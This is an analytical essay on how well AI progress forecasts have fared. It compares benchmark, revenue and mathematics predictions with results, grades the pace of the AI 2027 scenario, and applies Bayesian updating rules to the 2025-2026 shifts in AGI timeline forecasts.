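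One can also check the inputs to a long-range forecast. Cotra's 2020 median of 2052 for transformative AI depended on how much companies would spend, how fast chips would get cheaper and how fast methods would improve. In a review quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post grading *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander found that she was close on the first two but far too low on the third. She had assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243. Her estimate came mainly from research on one fairly easy task, for which most of the simple improvements had already been made. She had said that she was least certain about this input.

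### Test scores and time horizons

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what he, superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and company heads had expected. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could compare his answers with other members'.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
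| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

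On the first two questions, Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, so most members were even further off.

He blames two mistakes. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what low scores meant. On these tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A hypothetical score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will forecast 10%.

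In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company heads were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The superforecasters' difficulty seems to be specific to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts, covering nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than either group had expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters' predictions were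 further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

In a later study, the institute asked biologists and forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test. According to Daily Planet, the median biologist answered 2030 and the median forecaster 2034. The researchers then gave the test to OpenAI's o3, an existing model, and found that it already performed as well as a top team.

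### A group that was not too slow

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey about 2025 did much better on test scores. They came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. The survey had eleven questions, five of them about tests related to AI research. Epoch AI gives these results, with the scores as they stood when the survey opened:

| Question, for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
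|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
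| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The other four questions were whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, to which forecasters gave only 30%, doubting that models could help novices much. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion.

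The survey group got FrontierMath right. Its median forecast was 40% for the end of 2025, while most of the panel that Todd joined months later expected less than 32% a year after that. But the survey group had some luck with timing. About a week after Cotra sent in her answers, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, so anyone who answered later started from a much higher score. The group's worst miss on a test was Cybench, partly because some forecasters thought developers wouldn't want to publish a high hacking score that would bring them more scrutiny.

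### Revenue

The same forecasters underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that level. It actually grew about 4.8-fold.

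Cotra's forecasts were too high for every test except FrontierMath. She forecast about $17 billion in revenue, which was too low. In Planned Obsolescence, she pointed out that this is the opposite of the usual complaint that people overrate how useful AI will be. Her next forecast for the three companies was $110 billion in revenue by December 2026, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had almost reached $110 billion by July.

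*AI 2027* was also too low. It forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. Todd may have overcorrected in his latest forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

### A famous problem in mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. By October, as Todd notes, it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

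Other groups' forecasts were closer, though still too late. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

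Grading a forecast only as true or false can hide how close it was. The LessWrong writer jessicata collects public predictions about AI each year and grades those whose deadlines have passed. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. She correctly marked this prediction false. AI solved one about nine months after his deadline, when the median researcher's predicted date was still 28 years away.

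The 2054 figure is a median, so the researchers may well have given some chance to a date before 2027. It is also the best-known miss. But it is the closest thing to a scored AGI forecast, because the question was long-range and concerned an ability that many people thought AI would lack for decades.

### Dates that came and went

Forecasts that get into the news tend to overestimate AI instead, as did most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by then. Amodei had said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, counts both as misses, along with Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, which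 was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. Amodei didn't specify whether he meant lines of code or useful work, and readers of jessicata's list disagreed about which to count. She also warns that bold predictions about next year come mostly from people who expect a lot from AI, so a list of such predictions will make forecasters in general look too optimistic. Skeptics who set dates for their predictions were sometimes right. Marcus predicted that no system would manage more than four tasks on a list of hard ones by the end of 2025, and none did.

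Counts of right and wrong predictions are hard to interpret without knowing how likely the forecasters thought each one was. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, and its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A 48% success rate is poor if the forecasters thought each prediction nearly certain, but about what they should expect if they gave each one a 50% chance. Many of the predictions were also about deals and regulation, and skill at predicting those may have little to do with skill at judging AI progress.

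Todd's rule that company heads who say six months mean six to 18 is a more useful summary, but the range becomes very wide for longer forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, about two years away. Under the rule, it could arrive as late as early 2031, though nobody has shown that the factor of three holds for forecasts that long. Anthropic's forecast can soon be tested against events. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the description of powerful AI specific enough to check, and gave it about a 6% chance of arriving on time.

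### The pace of events against *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project scores its scenario by how fast real events are following it. Lifland and Kokotajlo write a detailed scenario, later check whether events have roughly followed it, and then stretch or compress the rest of the timetable. A pace of 1 means events are happening as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months to get there. Measured by elapsed time, that is about one third of the predicted pace.

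In the first grading, in February 2026, overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI earning about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind, with the best score reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 after the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve the team had intended, and 0.66 times when measured against the faulty curve on its published graph.

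The overall figure depends a good deal on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower range because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so a direct average would give that category almost half the weight.

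By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team had more data by then but had also removed some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the slowest of these, so removing it probably explains part of the rise.

Dividing the scenario's time spans by a pace of progress gives dates. The scenario's decisive period runs from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication.

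| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Events can therefore move more slowly than *AI 2027* describes and still move faster than some of its authors expected. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2031. At 75% of the scenario's pace, even superintelligence would arrive more than two years before that.

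The division assumes that the pace so far will hold for the rest of the story. That is doubtful, because the later part depends on AI speeding up its own development, and little of the data from 2025 tests that. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Allowing for this moved the decisive period from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

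The measure closest to that part of the story has been the least stable. In the first grading, AI's effect on the speed of AI research had a pace of only 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this effect directly, and that the figure was so low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the effect in April 2025, when the scenario starts. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that by November the effect was five months ahead of the scenario. It went from the worst measure to one of the best in nine months, so a single overall pace needs wide error bars.

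Some of the scenario's predictions can't be expressed as a pace. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leading American companies were at most about two months apart when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter has China merging its AI projects, which had not happened by August 2026. The team called its prediction about public concern over AI its biggest error, since the survey it had chosen to measure this hardly changed.

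### From next year's tests to the date of AGI

The strongest reason to revise AGI forecasts after these results is that people often rely on the same sense of how fast AI is improving to make both kinds of prediction. Someone who expected AI to reach a score in 2030 that it reached in 2026 probably also placed AGI too late. The researchers who expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in 2054 come from the same population that, in surveys, predicted machines able to do every task by 2047, so the 2047 forecast now deserves less trust.

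The best evidence on the other side comes from the 2025 survey. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Epoch AI found that those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

However, this comparison covers only a narrow range of opinion. Since 90% of the participants expected the milestone by 2040, it mostly compares people who said 2028 with people who said 2035, and it can't show whether someone who says 2060 would have done as well. Todd's comparison covers a wider range of people, and the groups that tend to give later AGI dates did worse in it. But his questions provide fewer separate tests than they seem to. Most of the misses happened because progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so a forecaster who guessed that one thing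 correctly would look good on nearly every line of his table.

Lifland and Erdil also disagree about what test scores mean. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2045, and a reader thinks each equally likely to be right. If the first person had given this year's test scores a 30% chance beforehand and the second had given them 10%, the results should raise the reader's confidence in the first to 75%. If the second person also expected high scores, but thinks they have little to do with replacing workers, both would have given 30% and the reader should stay at 50%. Tests such as RE-Bench have quick feedback and few things going on at once, unlike most real research, so the second person's view isn't unreasonable.

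Economic effects would be a better test of the two views, but the evidence so far is mixed. Nearly everyone, including Todd, expected little change in output and employment by now. Todd confirms that there has been little, which favors neither view because both camps predicted it. Revenue is more informative because customers pay for work that is useful to them, and it has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. Erdil had already said that revenue growth could show his forecast was too slow. In a 2025 forecast that jessicata recorded, he wrote that extrapolating revenue growth would give full automation of remote work in ten years, but he gave that about a 30% chance because he expected growth to slow. It hasn't slowed yet, though revenue of $100 billion a year is only half a percent of the $20 trillion that he estimated remote work pays worldwide.

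## What a changed forecast can and cannot tell us

At the end of his FutureSearch blog post on the chart, Schwarz wrote, "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the laws of probability. Schwarz admitted that he more or less knew which way he would move next, and he took this as a reason to revise immediately. If he is right, anyone who has watched the forecasts move earlier during 2026 should move their own date even earlier, without waiting for more evidence.

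The remark is close to a real rule, but the rule concerns the average revision, not its direction.

### What the rule requires

Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, with each weighted by how likely it is. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this in a few lines. If H is a hypothesis and E is some evidence that may or may not turn up, then

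P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the person's present belief in H, and the right side is the average of the two beliefs that could replace it. If the right side were higher, the person would already have a reason to believe H more strongly.

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, and thinks it 80% likely that next year's models will raise this to 60%. Their current forecast should equal the average of their possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. The rise to 60% contributes 48 percentage points to that average (80% of 60), so the other 20% of cases must contribute the remaining two, which means the forecast has to fall to 10% in those cases. This person can predict the direction of their next revision four times out of five and still be reasoning well, as long as a disappointment moves their forecast four times as far as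 a success.

Schwarz should revise his forecast now only if he can't think of a disappointment likely or large enough to balance the good news he expects.

Forecasts often move in predictable directions. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) responds to Yudkowsky's complaint about people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Its example is the 2022 French election. In January, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. If a favorable development would raise that to 63% and an unfavorable one would lower it to 54%, the expected change is zero only if the favorable one is twice as likely. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should therefore also think that the next piece of news will probably be good for him.

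People should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023) applies this to people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. They should expect to worry less as evidence comes in, so it is a warning sign if they keep worrying more. The same applies to dates. Cotra's medians went from 2052 to 2040 to about 2036, and although the milestone changed, it is fair to ask whether the method tends to give dates that are too late.

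Carlsmith also says that people should not think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. By the same reasoning, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should think it at most 25% likely that their estimate will ever reach 20%. A fourfold rise is therefore unusual, but it doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was a mistake.

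### Why a date can drift later without bad news

Schwarz's chart plots median dates, and the rule doesn't hold for medians while AGI has not arrived. The table shows how three invented forecasts change as years pass and the forecaster learns only that AGI still hasn't arrived. The last row uses the forecast from the first section, in which 2027 is the most likely year.

| Forecast | Median at the start | After one year | After two | After three |
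|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time from the start of 2026 to the start of 2036 | Start of 2031 | Mid-2031 | Start of 2032 | Mid-2032 |
| A 10% chance each year, from 2026 | Summer 2032 | Summer 2033 | Summer 2034 | Summer 2035 |
| 2027 most likely, with a long tail, from 2025 | End of 2030 | March 2031 | March 2032 | February 2034 |

In the first row, the first year rules out the earliest tenth of the possibilities, which moves the median half a year later. With a constant yearly chance, the median moves a full year later every year, so a forecaster who always says "six or seven years away" may be consistent. In the last row, the median moves slowly at first and then faster, because the forecaster thought 2027 was the most likely year and it has passed.

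The probabilities behind these dates still follow the rule. In the first row, the chance of AGI by the start of 2031 begins at 50%. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives during 2026, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 44.4%. The weighted average is 50%. But people will publish new dates in 2027 only if AGI hasn't arrived, so all of those dates will come from the case where the probability fell.

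A forecast can therefore move later just because time passes without AGI arriving, but it moves earlier only in response to evidence that AGI is closer. This makes the chart's recent shifts in the two directions unequal as evidence. The passage of time explains some of the drift toward later dates in 2025, though it can't explain much of Kokotajlo's. His most likely year was 2027, so nine uneventful months of 2025 should have moved his forecast a few months later, as in the last row, but his median moved by about two and a half years. In early 2026 he and Lifland moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, even though the passage of time alone would have moved them later, so the news they were responding to had a slightly larger effect than the revision shows.

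Lewis points out a tendency that can offset the effect of time passing. When a forecast has a long tail, a person who learns more will usually find that events are following the most likely course, and their average will drift towards it. Less often, they will learn something that moves their average far out along the tail. A forecaster whose most likely year is well before their average might therefore expect several small moves to earlier dates and one big move to a later date. Schwarz's feeling about his next revision could reflect this pattern, in which case he didn't need to act on it.

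### Testing whether beliefs move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for whether people change their minds too often. It compares the movement in a person's probability p, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the fall in their uncertainty. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a good Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because one should change one's mind only when one has learned something.

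The earlier example passes because the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. The move from 50% to 60% has an 80% chance and counts as 0.01, and the move from 50% to 10% has a 20% chance and counts as 0.16, so the average movement is 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.24 or 0.09, which averages 0.21, so it also falls by 0.04. Someone who swings between 40% and 60% every few months would fail, because their movement keeps adding up while they become no surer.

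Augenblick and Rabin tried this on more than 3,000 forecasters who answered questions about nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters moved their estimates 20% too much, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount.

Schwarz's fifteen entries, several of which moved later and then earlier again, provide far too little data for the same test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement reaches at least 3. A question that starts at 50% produces 0.25 of movement on average by the time it is answered, so the test would need about a dozen such questions. The chart has one, which is still open. With four dates, each entry can have at most three revisions, or 45 across all fifteen. If every revision were a jump of 20 percentage points, total movement would be 1.8, and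 a single forecaster's would be 0.12.

A worse problem is that the entries are dates instead of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when people report only an expected value, such as next year's inflation rate, no sequence of reports can rule out Bayesian updating unless we also know how uncertain they were. The same problem applies to a median. A forecast that swings between 2030 and 2035 may be reasonable for someone who thinks AGI could plausibly arrive as late as 2070, even though the swings look erratic. Schwarz had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges, so they can't supply the missing information.

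Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same with their harder problem, they would revise their forecasts slightly too much after every new model and too little after something like METR's report on Anthropic. This is a guess that the chart can't confirm.

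### What the agreement of early 2026 is worth

Schwarz names only three of the people whose forecasts moved earlier between January and April 2026. If each forecast were independent and equally likely to move earlier or later, all three would move earlier one time in eight. But people would have found it just as striking if all three had moved later, so the chance of a unanimous result is one in four, which is hardly worth remarking on. The chance of all fifteen entries moving earlier would be one in 32,768. The full count of those that did is unknown, so by this calculation the pattern could be anything from unremarkable to extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

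Coin flips are a poor model in any case, because forecasters can be responding to the same evidence. Suppose they all watch one graph, which is equally likely to point to an earlier or a later date, and each has a 90% chance of moving the way it points. The chance that three forecasters all move earlier is then about 36%, and for fifteen it is about 10%. If the fifteen moved independently, like coin flips, the chance would be about one in 33,000.

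In April 2026, AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Schwarz's team had relied on it too. In November, the METR report was the largest single influence on everyone who wrote the new forecast, according to Lifland and colleagues.

Forecasters also learn from one another. In April, AI Futures Project gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner than the team did and were "doubling down." It applied the rule above, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do has to count a little in favor of that date. Schwarz goes further and treats his guesses about other people's next revisions as evidence for his own.

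This is fine, but it makes it easy to count one fact several times. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one person after another announce that they now believe something, without learning what convinced them. Each announcement should shift the listener's belief a little. The shifts may well add up to more than the original evidence justifies, and then the listener should reverse some of them. Extrapolating the trend, as Schwarz was tempted to do, would make the error bigger.

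FutureSearch had drawn a different lesson from the agreement of 2025. When the *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's date later that year, Schwarz took it as light evidence that his company had been right to differ from them. Lewis explains why the evidence can be no more than light. If a good crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, a rival says 99% every time, and nine of the events happen, then the crowd drifts up towards the rival nine times. The rival seems to have seen it coming, but has a worse overall score (0.196 against 0.180 on a standard measure of error, where lower is better) because the one miss is penalised so heavily. Within six months, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved back the other way.

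Publishing mainly after a surprise distorts the picture further. AI Futures Project opened its scheduled August 2026 post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by saying that the team's dates had hardly changed. Few people without a schedule would have published that. This selection needn't favor earlier dates over later ones, but when a season's most exciting news points one way, the people with a reason to write will mostly be those who changed their dates in that direction.

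The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful check on the compilation, because its members answer whether or not they have anything new to report. They also came to expect more from AI, though far less uniformly, so the direction of the shift on the chart was real.

### Three eras, or three sizes of surprise

Two of Schwarz's three eras, the OpenAI era of 2023 and 2024 and the Anthropic era of 2026, match the reasons forecasters themselves gave fairly well. 80,000 Hours attributes the enthusiasm at the end of 2024 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In its April 2026 update, AI Futures Project cited Claude Opus 4.6 and the sales of Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

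Even so, the 2026 label is too narrow, since Wiblin's account of that year's change of mood includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI.

The 2025 era of xAI, Meta and Gemini has almost no support. None of the reasons Schwarz quotes for forecasts moving later that year mentions any of the three. The best-documented disappointment of that summer concerned OpenAI. Greenblatt had thought a big jump possible from much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training runs far larger than GPT-4's, but the jump didn't happen even after large runs such as GPT-5's.

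That suggests a better explanation than the eras, and one that doesn't depend on which company was ahead. Forecasters revise when progress differs from what they expected, so they can move their forecasts later in a year of record progress if they expected even more, or earlier in a mediocre year if they expected less. In early 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier, saying coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

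### Were the November revisions overdue?

Mowshowitz approved of the direction of the large revisions in November 2026 but was unimpressed by the people making them, many of whom seemed to him to be "fixing their failure to update previously." Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress in public for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate alongside Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain. He said he made only minor changes to his own forecast because he had already made the major ones.

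The rule on averages shows why his question is the right one. A forecaster might give a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if the companies' accounts are accurate and 15% if they aren't (all these figures are invented). The table shows what probability this person should give before METR reports, depending on how likely they think METR is to confirm the companies' accounts.

| Chance that METR confirms the accounts | Forecast before the report | Forecast after confirmation | Change |
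|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| 90% | 55.5% | 60% | 4.5 points |

A big jump in November is reasonable in the first row, but in the second it means that the person had failed to use what they already believed. So the dispute is about how surprising METR's finding should have been.

It was very surprising to the forecasters. The AI Futures Model had put the chance of it below 4%, and Mowshowitz himself notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The companies' claims were also less credible than METR's, because the companies profit when people believe them and outsiders such as Redwood Research had given reasons for discounting their forecasts. Even a reader who trusted Anthropic completely would have learned something in November, because the company had said publicly in August that the speed-up was less than twofold.

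This is a good defense of revising in November, but it doesn't defend the October forecasts as well. Giving an outcome a 1-in-25 chance when the companies were openly describing something close to it looks overconfident, and Todd's finding that nearly everyone had underestimated AI for 18 months also suggests overconfidence. The estimate published with Opus 5.5 should have led people to revise their forecasts in September.

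AI Futures Project published forecasts in August and November but none in between, so we can't tell when in those twelve weeks the group changed its mind. Its November update lists hypotheses about why its model was wrong, and the group hasn't blamed bad luck or bad timing.
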